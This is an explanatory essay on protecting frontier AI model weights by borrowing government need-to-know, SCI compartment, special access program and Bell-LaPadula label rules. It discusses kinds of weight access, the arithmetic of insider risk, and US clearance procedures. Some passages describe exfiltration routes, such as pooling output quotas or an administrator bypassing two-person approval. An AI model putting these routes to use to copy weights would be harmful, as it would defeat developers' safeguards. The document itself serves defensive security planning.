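# Need-to-Know and Compartmented Access as a Model for Protecting AI Model Weights

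## Model weights and the different kinds of access to them

Under the need-to-know rule, even a trusted person gets only the information a specific task requires. Governments apply this rule to their most sensitive secrets by dividing them into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access. A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with secrets up to a given level, but even the highest clearance does not by itself give access to any compartment.

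Many security specialists would like AI companies to guard the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, about as carefully as the government guards classified intelligence. The US research organization RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts and, for the strictest case it considered, called for protection equivalent to that of top-secret compartmented intelligence. Whether need-to-know and compartmented access suit weights depends on what weights are and on what it means to have access to them.

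A language model takes in text and calculates a score for every possible next piece of text. Software converts the input into lists of numbers and, through dozens of layers, multiplies them by other numbers stored in large tables, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts well, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned. The architecture, which specifies how the tables are used in the calculation, takes up very little space by comparison.

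A model's weights contain the results of all the expensive work that went into building it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model takes computing power, data and know-how, but a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and hardware to run them. RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

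Companies that keep their weights secret usually keep the size secret too, so the most reliable figures come from models that anyone can download. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format. At half a byte per weight, that is about 1.4 terabytes. The download is a little larger, roughly 1.56 terabytes according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model's November 2026 successor has the same number of weights.

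Only rough estimates exist for the sizes of closed models. Alan D. Thompson, who tracks model sizes, reports one by Bojie Li of Pine AI, who estimated model size from the number of facts a model can recall. Li put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion weights, with a 90% range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, or 1.6 to 14 terabytes at four bits per weight. Frontier models have not grown steadily. Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated that the original GPT-4o had around 200 billion weights, probably about a tenth as many as GPT-4. At four bits per weight, GPT-4o would take up about 100 gigabytes, which would fit in a phone's storage.

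RAND considers large files an advantage for the defender, since a terabyte leaving the network is easier to spot than a page of text. But Kimi K3 still fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a one-gigabit connection would move it in about three and a half hours. Running it is harder because Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that AI models run on. A rival company or a state could obtain that many, but most individuals could not.

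Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft and cannot retrieve the copy. A company can change a stolen password, but stolen weights keep working on any suitable machine, without the developer's filters and monitoring, and whoever holds them can pass them on. RAND's 2024 report counted one certain and one debatable case of a leading model leaking irretrievably, citing news stories about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

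### Six kinds of access

The phrase "access to the weights" covers at least six kinds of access, and most jobs at an AI company require one or two of them.

| Kind of access | What it allows | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | Reading out the numbers and storing them elsewhere | Almost nobody in daily work; a few people who set up new data centers |
| Running code beside it | Running one's own programs on a machine that has the weights in memory | Interpretability researcher, often the training engineer |
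| Changing it | Training the model further or overwriting weights | Training engineer |
| Querying the model | Sending text and getting text back | Product engineer, and most other staff |
| Administering the machines | Opening accounts, handling encryption keys, installing software | System administrator |
| Touching the hardware | Opening racks, swapping drives, plugging in cables | Data-center technician |

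A product engineer can build applications on top of a model with the same access as a paying customer. This access still allows distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had used distillation to extract capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Distillation takes an enormous number of queries and produces an imitation, whereas someone who copies the weight file has the model itself.

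A training engineer needs to change the weights but does not need to see them. RAND sketches how an engineer could fine-tune a finished model, that is, train it further, from outside the machine that holds the weights. The machine offers two functions. One takes the numerical form of a text and returns the output of the model's final layer. The other takes the corrections for that final layer, works them backwards through the model, and returns only what comes out at the input end. This does not protect against sabotage, the separate danger of this kind of access. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results of stolen or altered weights.

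Interpretability researchers' access to weights is hard to restrict because they study what goes on inside a model. They need to stop the calculation at arbitrary points, inspect the values there, and write new code for every question. Much of the popular software for this work gives users full access to the weights, so RAND notes that it doesn't meet the requirements of any of the three arrangements it suggests for people who work with weights. The first arrangement lets users call only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Even a function that returns a single weight can be abused, because a user can call it repeatedly until they have copied the whole file.

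The second arrangement suits researchers better. They can run any code they like on a server that limits how much data it sends back. RAND's example limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, at which copying Kimi K3 would take about 445 years. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Pooled, those quotas would be enough to copy all of Kimi K3 in 31 months and a quarter of it in eight. RAND warns that a quarter might be enough to be dangerous in models of this design, which use only some of their weights for each word. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who controls the software that counts the quotas would not need their help. Copying a model as small as the estimate for GPT-4o would take two months at the pooled rate. RAND concedes that output limits may stop working if small models become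 dangerous.

In the third arrangement, researchers can use the weights however they want on a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. This is the most flexible of the three arrangements and the most expensive to extend to many people.

Data-center technicians, cleaners and repair crews can physically reach the hardware without an account on any of these systems. Physical access is one of the oldest ways to break into a system. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed devices that recorded keystrokes. Encrypting the weights does not solve this problem, because a planted device can stay in place until a legitimate user decrypts them.

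System administrators might never open the weights file, but they can give themselves or others the right to open it. RAND therefore puts editing the code that guards the weights in the same category as direct access to them.

### Knowing and touching

Classification controls what people know. Someone who has learned an agent's name or how a weapon works cannot unlearn it or leave it at work. Governments therefore put great effort into deciding who may learn what, and they admit people to compartments through a formal read-in.

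Nobody can memorize a model's weights. Reading out Kimi K3's numbers at one a second, without sleeping, would take a person almost 89,000 years. An engineer can work on a model for a decade and leave remembering essentially none of its weights. RAND's isolated room depends on the fact that people can carry out too little in memory or on paper to matter. But the engineer will remember the architecture, which is small enough to travel "in the mind of an engineer", and any algorithmic insights, which are techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Traditional limits on who may learn what apply to this knowledge almost unchanged.

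The security of model weights depends mainly on who can access or move them, and hardly at all on who understands them. A cleaner who knows nothing about neural networks can carry a drive out of the building, while the scientist who designed the model may not need to be able to copy it.

Clearance still works fairly well after this shift, since a company wants honest people near its servers whatever they understand. Need-to-know has to become more specific, so that it covers a particular kind of access for a particular task. A compartment for weights is a set of machines together with the list of people and accounts that can reach them. This is in one way easier to police than a secret in someone's head, because a former employee who never made a copy can't pass on the weights once the company closes the account and takes back the badge. But a leak can also do more damage, since one successful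 copy contains all the weights, while a spy who passes on facts usually reveals only part of the picture.

### The arithmetic of access lists

An insider is someone who can do harm through access they were properly given. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed about how few people should have access. Some thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND's benchmark for stopping insiders, the third of five security levels, sets a different cap for each kind of access: 100 people may run arbitrary code with limited output, 50 may use the isolated room, and 20 may make copies.

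A simple calculation illustrates how these caps affect the risk of theft. Suppose each person on a list has a 0.1% chance of becoming a thief in a given year, independently of everyone else. The 0.1% is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, not a measured rate. The chance that a list of n people contains at least one thief is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Under two-person control, a sensitive action needs two authorized people, so a theft requires at least two thieves on the list. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ − n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹, where the last term is the probability of exactly one thief.

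| People on the list | At least one thief in a year | At least two thieves in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

A list of 1,000 people is more likely than not to include a thief in any given year. In the right-hand column, requiring a second person cuts the risk by a factor of about 40 on a list of 50, but only 2.4 on a list of 1,000. Two-person control is therefore no substitute for a short list, and it works best when the list is already short. The column somewhat overstates the risk, because two thieves would also have to find each other, and sounding out a colleague about a crime is risky.

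The assumed rate matters as much as the length of the list. At 1% a year, a list of 50 people has a 39% chance of containing at least one thief and a 9% chance of containing at least two. To try to lower the rate, companies can follow RAND's recommendations to screen people with access to weights extensively every six months and train everyone in what to report. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

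The weakest assumption in the calculation is that corrupt insiders appear independently of each other, because they do not always do so. RAND describes intelligence services that recruit and train people before they apply for a job, then help them become strong candidates for sensitive roles. A service that has done this once knows how to get through that company's hiring process, and has good reason to try again if it learns that copying the weights takes two people. If the first thief on a list of 50 people has a partner one time in ten, the chance of a pair is about 0.5% a year, four times the figure in the table.

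Recruiting an insider can have the same effect. According to RAND, a foreign intelligence service need not reveal itself to the employee it approaches, and can invent a cause that fits the employee's convictions, such as the belief that AI is advancing too fast or that the company should be more open. Colleagues often share such convictions, so a story that works on one employee may well work on others.

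A careless approver does more damage than either, because then a single thief is enough. If the second person approves one request in five without reading it, and the thief tries once, the yearly risk on a list of 50 is about 1%, eight times the figure for two thieves. A patient thief who can disguise the request as routine work will try more than once, and the risk rises toward the 4.9% for a list with no second person. For full copies, RAND's safeguard is to have several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy, which helps only if the executive reads the request. RAND also insists that nobody be able to bypass the second approval through a software override or another route to the same files. An administrator who can reset both approvers' passwords is able to bypass it.

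## How sensitive compartmented information admits and removes a person

Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is US intelligence that agencies hold in formal compartments. Classification levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) reflect how much damage a leak could do. A compartment adds a further restriction to the level and is not itself a level above Top Secret. ODNI's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), better known as Directive 703, defines SCI as classified intelligence "concerning or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes" that has to stay within access control systems established by the Director of National Intelligence, who heads ODNI and oversees the US intelligence agencies.

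Compartments mostly protect how the government learned something. Officials might admit in public that they know about a foreign missile test, but not that they learned of it by reading a certain general's messages, because a general who found out would stop sending them.

### The legal basis

Executive orders set nearly all the rules on classification, with nuclear weapons information the main exception, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The current order is Executive Order 13526 of December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives oversees how agencies carry it out. Under the order, a person may access classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the information.

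A person has a need-to-know when an executive branch official determines that they require "specific classified information" to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function. The determination covers particular information rather than a whole subject.

The executive order defines access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information. That wording suits documents, but a company that applied the rule to model weights would have to rewrite it to cover copying, running and altering them.

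SCI is also based on a statute, the National Security Act of 1947, as amended, which makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for protecting sources and methods and for setting uniform procedures for access to SCI. The director does this through numbered directives: 703 on protecting the information, 704 on the people and 705 on the buildings. The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012) turns these policies into steps for security officers.

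Few of these texts have changed lately. In July 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the renamed Department of War's official list of its manuals, still included all three volumes of the SCI manual, last changed in 2020. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived official list, includes all three directives but carries a notice that the policies are under review. The main developments of 2025 and 2026 concern the rooms where people work with SCI.

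### The control systems

Agencies divide SCI into control systems, and people gain access to each one separately. The Defense Department's manual names four.

| Control system | What it covers | What a leak could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Special Intelligence (SI) | Intelligence from intercepted communications | Whose messages the US can read |
| Gamma | An especially sensitive part of SI | The most valuable intercepts |
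| Talent Keyhole (TK) | Intelligence from satellites and other overhead collection | What the satellites can detect |
| HUMINT Control System (HCS) | Intelligence from human sources | Who is informing |

The manual does not apply to the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency or the National Reconnaissance Office, which follow separate rules. These agencies produce much of the intelligence in SI and TK.

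### From nomination to read-in

If a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency needs intercepted communications for a new job studying foreign missile tests, her office must show that the job requires SCI before anyone investigates her. The executive order sets this sequence for every agency. The Department of Defense says one reason for it is that investigating people who turn out not to need access wastes money. Offices should nominate only people who will stay in the job for more than a year after their read-in.

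A security officer interviews the analyst, investigators look into her background, and an adjudicator compares what they find with the standards in ODNI's *Personnel Security Standards and Procedures Governing Eligibility for Access* (2008), known as Directive 704. She must be a US citizen, have excellent character and sound judgment, and be "unquestionably loyal to the United States". The adjudicator also considers the people she is close to, because a foreign service or a criminal group could threaten them to put pressure on her. Agencies may require a polygraph test.

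The head of an intelligence agency can admit someone who falls short of the standards if the specific risk is manageable, and the reasons go into that person's security file. Only the Director of National Intelligence or the director's designee can waive the citizenship rule, based on a letter showing a compelling need. All these decisions are discretionary, and nobody has a right to SCI access.

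If the analyst meets the standards, other agencies generally have to accept that finding as long as her investigation is less than seven years old and she needed no exceptions. Each agency still decides for itself whether she needs its information, so if she moves to a different agency, she keeps her eligibility but her new employer has to decide again what she needs to know.

At the Defense Department, the head of an intelligence organization makes that decision or delegates it to a senior intelligence official, who may not delegate it further. Nobody has a need to know "solely by virtue of rank, title, or position". The official approves our analyst for SI, which her first project requires, but not for TK.

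A weakness of this arrangement is that the approving official usually belongs to the organization that wants the work done, and so has a reason to say yes. The rules for contractors are somewhat stricter. A contract has to include a certification that the work requires SCI, the senior intelligence official at the place of work has to approve the need, and the government's representative on the contract has to endorse it. So a contractor can't decide alone that its employees need SCI, but an AI company that guards its own weights both employs the people and approves their access.

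Next the analyst signs a nondisclosure statement. She may raise objections, and the officer may not put her under duress, but she cannot change the wording. If she refuses to sign, she gets no access. A member of the military or a federal employee must witness and accept her signature. The statement binds her for life, and nobody can revoke or waive it. It also requires her to submit future writing for review before publication. The government keeps the original for at least 70 years or until she dies. Sometimes the fact that a particular person signed is also classified, because it could reveal that person's link to a program.

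A security officer then reads the analyst in, a step the manual calls indoctrination. The officer explains what the SI system protects, how to report a problem, and how to check whether someone else has access to SI. The last point matters every day because the analyst will have to decide which colleagues she can discuss SI with. She also gets a briefing on local conditions and rules.

The security officer enters her SI access in the department's personnel database, which serves as the access list. The database must show every read-in and read-out, and officials must be able to count the accesses they have granted, denied, suspended and revoked. An entry is valid only while a particular security office owns it, and that ownership indicates that her need to know continues. The same rule would be useful for a list of people with access to model weights, because an account without an owner can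 easily outlast the job that justified it.

The intelligence agencies also share a database called Scattered Castles, which ODNI designates as the authoritative source for confirming SCI access and arranging visits. When the analyst goes to a meeting at another agency, the hosts can check her access there instead of relying on her word.

Some people need SCI for a single task, such as a military exercise. The Department of Defense allows them access for up to 180 days, and their record must include the date it automatically ends. Anyone who wants an extension must get it before that date. Reservists get only the SCI that a tour of duty requires.

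In an emergency, ODNI's Directive 703 allows an agency to disclose SCI to an ineligible person. The disclosure must be to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country, and there must be too little time for normal approval, generally less than 12 hours. The agency must limit what it discloses and to how many people, and inform the originator within 24 hours or as soon as the emergency permits.

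### Work inside a SCIF

The analyst cannot read SI at an ordinary desk. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), or Directive 705, restricts the processing, storage, use and discussion of SCI to accredited facilities, known as SCIFs. An agency can waive the construction requirements for a room if it documents why its mission requires the waiver. The official who grants the waiver cannot also accredit the room.

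In *Modernizing the Secure Area*, Fisher (2026) writes about these rooms as a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, a defense contractor. Most look like normal offices apart from heavy doors, unusual locks and the absence of personal electronic devices. A SCIF also has to keep radio emissions from escaping, so builders pay particular attention to doorways, wiring, air conditioning and sprinklers, which can create gaps in the shielding. A SCIF costs several times as much to build as ordinary office space. American companies have more than ten thousand secure areas, including rooms with less strict requirements than a SCIF.

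Directive 705 let existing SCIFs keep operating under the standards in force when they were last accredited, so older rooms could fall short of newer standards. According to Fisher, the Director of National Intelligence ordered in January 2025 that every SCIF in the country meet the current requirements by the end of 2028, because rivals such as China and Russia had become much better at intercepting electronic signals. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) called that year's update the largest change to SCIF standards in 15 years.

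The deadline is no longer in place. Fisher still gave it in July 2026, but the property firm Cushman & Wakefield reports that a May 4, 2026 memo removed the planning mechanism contractors had used to prepare for 2028. The firm expects that new and existing SCIFs will probably have to meet the stricter requirements eventually. For now, the baseline remains version 1.5.1 of the *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), from the government's National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC).

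The analyst also has obligations outside work. ODNI's Directive 703 requires her to report any suspicious contact, and any close and continuing contact with foreign nationals outside her official duties, but not casual conversations. She generally needs approval and a security briefing before private trips abroad. The directive also calls for reporting standards that cover matters such as arrests, court appearances and contacts with the media.

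If someone with access decides to marry or move in with a foreign citizen, the Department of Defense has local security officers check the partner as far as they can. The officers weigh the value of keeping her access against the risk from the relationship and warn her in writing that her eligibility is under review. When a serious concern arises, her commander or another responsible official must immediately decide whether to suspend her access while the inquiry continues. This scrutiny goes well beyond most private employers' checks, and it addresses pressure and recruitment that a single background check at hiring would miss.

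### The read-out

When the analyst changes projects, her need to know may end even though nobody doubts her honesty. The Department of Defense then requires her office to cancel that access and debrief her, which is called reading her out. The same happens when she retires. A former employee who returns as an unpaid consultant can regain access for at most a year, and only if an official confirms the need.

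At the read-out, she again reviews the laws on espionage and unauthorized disclosure, and a statement of her remaining obligations under the agreement she signed. She acknowledges that she must report any attempt by an unauthorized person to get national security information from her, and she signs a debriefing form. The security officer records the read-out in the database and cancels any certifications for visits to other sites, because a host elsewhere might otherwise still admit her.

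The read-out relies on the law and on her remembering her obligations, and some of what she knows will stay sensitive for decades. The executive order generally declassifies historically valuable records after 25 years, but it exempts records that would reveal a confidential human source's identity, even after 50 years. For access to weights, closing the account achieves most of what a read-out is meant to achieve, and a lifelong promise of secrecy matters mainly for algorithmic insights.

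### The label rule

A document that contains SI and TK intelligence might have at the top the label TOP SECRET//SI/TK, which consists of a level and a set of compartments. In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at the MITRE Corporation expressed the rules for handling such labels mathematically so that a computer could enforce them.

Number the levels so that Confidential is 1, Secret is 2 and Top Secret is 3. Write a label as (L, C), where L is the level and C is the set of compartments. One label covers another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. In symbols, (L₁, C₁) covers (L₂, C₂) when

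L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₂ ⊆ C₁,

where ⊆ means that every member of the set on the left is also in the set on the right. A person may read a document only if the person's label covers the document's.

Our analyst holds Top Secret eligibility and SI, so her label is (3, {SI}). She asks for a missile report with the label (3, {SI, TK}). Her level is high enough, since 3 ≥ 3. But {SI, TK} is not contained in {SI}, because TK is missing, and the computer refuses. Her level cannot make up for the missing compartment, even with a document at a lower level:

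| Document | Level high enough? | Holds every compartment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, no compartments | Yes | Yes | She can read it |
| Top Secret, SI | Yes | Yes | She can read it |
| Top Secret, SI and TK | Yes | No, TK is missing | Refused |
| Secret, TK | Yes | No, TK is missing | Refused |

Labels therefore cannot all be ranked in a single order. A colleague with Top Secret and TK, but not SI, ranks neither above nor below the analyst. If the two write a report together, it takes the higher of their levels and all of their compartments, so it is labeled Top Secret, SI and TK, and neither of them could read the finished report.

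Suppose the analyst's project grows and she is now read into TK as well. She logs in with the label (3, {SI, TK}), opens the missile report, and tries to save a note in a folder for SI readers. The computer blocks her again. Bell and LaPadula's second rule lets someone write to a file only if the file's label covers their session's label, and {SI} does not include TK. The computer blocks the note even if it only gives the time of a meeting. To write it, she has to start a separate session with SI alone, in which she cannot open TK documents.

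This ban on writing to a lower label matters even when the analyst is honest. Bell and LaPadula were also worried about her software. A program with hidden malicious code runs with her permissions, so it can read whatever she can read. The ban stops the program from copying the missile report into the SI folder, even if she doesn't know the malicious code is there.

Together, the two rules prevent text from leaking through a chain of copies. If text passes from file A into a session and then into file B, the session's label must cover A's, and B's label must cover the session's. B's label therefore covers A's, so everyone who can read B could also have read A. This holds for any number of files and sessions, as long as the labels stay fixed.

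The guarantee covers only copying inside the computer. The analyst can still remember the report, write it down by hand or photograph it if she brings in a camera, which is why the SCIF rules matter. The computer's rules also don't prevent sabotage. In their basic form, they let an analyst who holds only SI write to, and possibly ruin, an SI and TK file that she is not allowed to read. Designers can prevent this by permitting writing only where the analyst's label matches the file's exactly.

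Agencies also have to make exceptions to the ban, or intelligence would never reach the people who act on it. A soldier may need to know where a missile launcher is but not which satellite found it. An authorized person removes the sensitive details and releases the rest under a lower label. In Bell and LaPadula's model, a program that does this is trusted and exempt from the ban.

The rule on writing suits model weights better than the rule on reading, because the main danger is that the file leaves the machine. But a company that gave its weights their own compartment would need an exception to that rule. A server with the weights in memory works at the weights' label, so every answer it sends to a customer is a write to a lower label, and a strict ban would prevent the company from selling access to the model. The company needs a trusted program that lets answers out and keeps the weights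 in, and that program becomes an obvious target for a thief. The output limits that RAND suggests for researchers could cap the damage if such a program fails.

### Originator control

Under the executive order, a US agency can usually pass classified information to another agency without asking the one that produced it, provided the new recipients meet the conditions for access. A producer that wants to control where its intelligence goes next can mark a document as needing prior approval, usually with ORCON, short for "originator controlled". Our analyst may be able to read an ORCON report in full and still need permission to pass it to another agency.

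For documents that predate June 28, 2010, ODNI's *ICD 710* requires the originator's approval for further sharing unless the originator has waived it or certain other conditions apply. ODNI's Directive 703 lets an agency use older intelligence in its own reports without this approval if the intelligence carries no restrictive marking and the agency removes every reference to sources, methods and the agency that produced it.

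Originator control requires the originating agency's approval in addition to the right label, so the decision stays with an organization that has something to lose. This slows access because someone at the agency has to answer each request.

### Whether this person needs this document today

A second analyst studies commercial shipping and also holds Top Secret, SI and TK. Both analysts' labels cover the missile report, so the label check admits both, even though only the first works on missiles. If the missile analyst moves to another project next month, the check will still admit her until somebody updates her access.

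The labels are too coarse to make the distinction. At any one level, four control systems can sort the entire workforce into at most 16 groups, or 12 if everyone with Gamma must also have SI. More compartments would give finer groups, and special access programs, which have stricter rules and shorter lists, do this to some extent. But each new compartment needs its own list, briefings and approvals. To express need-to-know exactly through labels alone, an agency would need almost a separate compartment for every document, with a list that changed whenever people's tasks did.

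In Bell and LaPadula's model, a request has to pass both the label checks and a check against a table that records which people may open which files. Someone who understands the work still has to decide what goes in the table, because the mathematics does not determine it.

The classified system gives much of that responsibility to whoever holds the document. The official pamphlet for the government's standard nondisclosure agreement, in a copy at The Black Vault, makes the holder responsible for confirming a requester's identity, clearance and need-to-know. The Department of Defense likewise expects people with approved access to seek out and share only what is essential to their assignment. When the shipping analyst asks the missile office for the report in person, a colleague can ask what it is for. On a network, a server may send her the file as soon as her label passes, without anyone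 asking what it is for. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, who both leaked secrets from classified networks, had valid clearances.

Agencies could make the shipping analyst enter a reason for each request, or restrict the missile report to the missile team. They have some grounds for hesitating, because the executive order also requires them to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions for access, and ODNI's Directive 703 requires that intelligence be discoverable. The analyst might recognize a vessel in the report that she has been tracking for months, and nobody could have given that as her reason for needing the report before she read it.

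Requests to copy model weights are rarely like this. A company generally knows in advance when it will open a data center, which machines there will run the model, and who has to move the file. It can approve one copy for that task and end the permission after the transfer, with little risk of denying the file to someone who would have found an unexpected use for it. Research on a model's internals is less predictable, so the same strictness would block more useful work there.

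## Special access programs and their short access lists

Each SCI control system covers a broad kind of intelligence, so many people need access to it. A special access program, or SAP, can cover a single aircraft, technology or operation, and it has its own list of people allowed access. It doesn't have to involve intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013) sorts the Defense Department's SAPs into intelligence, acquisition (developing and buying weapons), and operations and support. A program is a SAP if its safeguards exceed the normal ones for its classification level, and some SAP information is classified only as Secret.

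### Who may create a program

Under Executive Order 13526, only six officials and their principal deputies may create special access programs, unless the president authorizes someone else. The six are the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General, and the heads of the Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy departments. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that specific information is exceptionally vulnerable or under exceptional threat, and that the normal access rules for its classification level would not protect it well enough.

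Under the order, these officials must keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum". The number of people with access must be "reasonably small" and in proportion to the extra protection the program is meant to give. The order sets no figure, so a list of 50 and a list of 2,000 could both comply. The agency head or principal deputy must review every program each year, and officials who knowingly or negligently create or continue a program against the rules can lose their jobs.

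An AI company could easily make the required finding for the weights of its best model, because it cannot undo a theft. It would have more trouble making the finding for most of its other secrets. That difficulty is useful, because a company that puts everything in a compartment soon has to give nearly everyone access.

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) is stricter than the order and limits access to the minimum number of people necessary. A candidate must have a valid need to know, the right clearance and an acceptable security record. The candidate must also contribute to carrying out or overseeing the program, so an expert who would merely find the information useful does not qualify.

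The same directive also allows for wider access. It groups SAPs under broad umbrellas, which contain compartments and sub-compartments, and says that officials should consider whether a person could help related programs work together. Anyone with access to a SAP also gets access to the elements below it, unless the department makes an exception. Inherited access of this kind would be a mistake for model weights, because an engineer admitted to one model in a family would automatically gain access to its more capable successors.

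### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived programs

The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) distinguishes programs by what the government acknowledges about them and how much it tells Congress.

| Type | What people without access may learn | Who in Congress normally has access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That the program exists, but not its classified details | Members of the defense and intelligence committees, for programs their committee oversees, and a few committee staff |
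| Unacknowledged | Nothing, including whether it exists | The same people |
| Waived (a stricter kind of unacknowledged program) | Nothing, including whether it exists | On each committee, the chair, the ranking minority member, the staff directors and one security manager |

Legislators' personal staff have no access to any of the three types of special access program, so a committee chair can consult very few people about a waived program.

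Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code forbids the department to start a SAP until 30 days after the defense committees receive notice of it. The section also describes two annual reports, one giving each program's milestones and costs and the other justifying each new program and identifying existing ones that resemble it. According to a note in the Code, the requirement to submit these reports ended on December 31, 2021, although the department's 2024 directive still assigns an official to coordinate annual reviews and reports.

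The Secretary of Defense may leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give that information, and the reason for leaving it out, to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. Even the most secret program therefore has a few overseers outside the department. An AI company that trains a model in secret has no such overseers unless a law or its own rules require them.

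### A program access request, step by step

Suppose a special access program (SAP) is developing a coating that hides aircraft from radar, and its engineers want help from a chemist who works for a contractor. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets out how she would get access.

Someone already in the special access program must nominate a candidate and explain in a written program access request why she needs access. Her employer's contract must also authorize her access.

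The chemist fills out a screening questionnaire, unless she has done so within the past year, and explains any "yes" answer. She needs a final clearance that matches the program's level. She must also be enrolled in continuous vetting, which looks for new problems between full investigations. If she lacks one of these, the nominator can submit a letter of compelling need that describes her unique skills and explains why nobody else can do the job.

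A personnel vetting official then checks the candidate's file against the clearance databases. The official can ask for a closer look but cannot reject her. If all her answers are "no", the program's security officer reviews her need to know and records agreement or disagreement. If she answered "yes" to any question, perhaps because she has a close friend abroad, the program's manager reviews her need to know. The security officer then asks counterintelligence staff about current threats and makes a recommendation.

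The access approval authority, a government employee who gets yearly training for the role, makes the decision. A refusal must include reasons. The nominator may resubmit with a fuller justification, but only to the same office, which prevents them from seeking a more lenient one.

In the most restricted programs, the person who approves access may be the program's own manager, which creates the same conflict of interest as in SCI. The written recommendations leave evidence if the manager overrules a security officer, but they don't remove the conflict.

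Once approved, the chemist signs an agreement and receives the program briefing, the SAP version of a read-in. The briefing explains which information is critical and how to protect it. The program then records her access in a central database, which serves as its roster. Her file holds the request, the questionnaire, the signed agreement and records of her foreign travel, foreign contacts and any security violations.

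Every year she must confirm her questionnaire answers or complete a new form. She has to report private foreign trips at least 30 days ahead, and a visit to a foreign embassy in Washington counts as foreign travel. If she spends more than 180 days away from her usual post, the program debriefs her unless she still needs access where she is. The annual check covers her own circumstances, but the nominator does not have to show again that her task requires access. She can therefore stay on the access list after her work ends if nobody tells the security officer that she has finished.

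When a person no longer needs access to a program, a security officer debriefs her, collects all her program material and asks which safes she could open. If she refuses to sign the debriefing form, the officer debriefs her aloud in front of a witness. If she has disappeared, the officer has at most 30 days to find her before removing her from the program on paper, and must check that she has not kept any material.

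### Capping the number of positions

Some programs also limit how many people can have access at one time. The Department of Defense calls each slot a billet and assigns it to a particular job in a particular organization. If the coating program has 40 billets and all are full, the chemist has to wait for someone to leave, or the program has to ask for a 41st.

Without a cap on the access list, each request looks harmless because one more chemist hardly changes the risk. A cap makes the program compare her with the people who already have access. It also means that someone senior will notice the list growing, because they have to approve a longer one.

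Security staff and the people who run the program's computers count toward the total. If an AI company counted only researchers and left out the administrators of the machines that hold its weights, far more people would have access than its list showed. The department requires two billets for someone who serves in two capacities, such as a contractor who is also a reserve officer, so that it can end one access without affecting the other.

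Caps can also exclude people who need access. A manager may hold on to a billet in case it is needed later, while a specialist who could solve a current problem has to wait for one. A cap limits only how many people have access, so it works better for weights if the company sets a separate cap for each kind of access, as RAND's benchmark does.

### What the extra security costs

The Joint Security Commission's *Redefining Security* (1994) reviewed defense and intelligence security after the Cold War and found that the system had reached "unacceptable levels of inefficiency, inequity, and cost". Contractors had to follow inconsistent, sometimes contradictory rules that were far stricter than those government agencies applied to the same information. The commission described locked containers inside locked strong rooms, in secure buildings, in fenced facilities with armed patrols, and considered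 this excessive even for the height of the Cold War.

The commission's chapter *Understanding Security Costs* gives ranges for direct security spending. The last column applies them to a program that costs $1 billion to run.

| Kind of program | Security as a share of operating costs | On a $1 billion program |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5–1% | $5–10 million |
| Acknowledged SAP or ordinary classified work | 1–3% | $10–30 million |
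| Unacknowledged | 3–10% | $30–100 million |

One SAP manager thought the share could reach 40%, but the commission concluded that nobody really knew what security cost. It suspected that the largest costs never appeared on a bill. For example, one contractor's employees had to change planes on the way to Boston so that nobody would connect their company with a secret site there.

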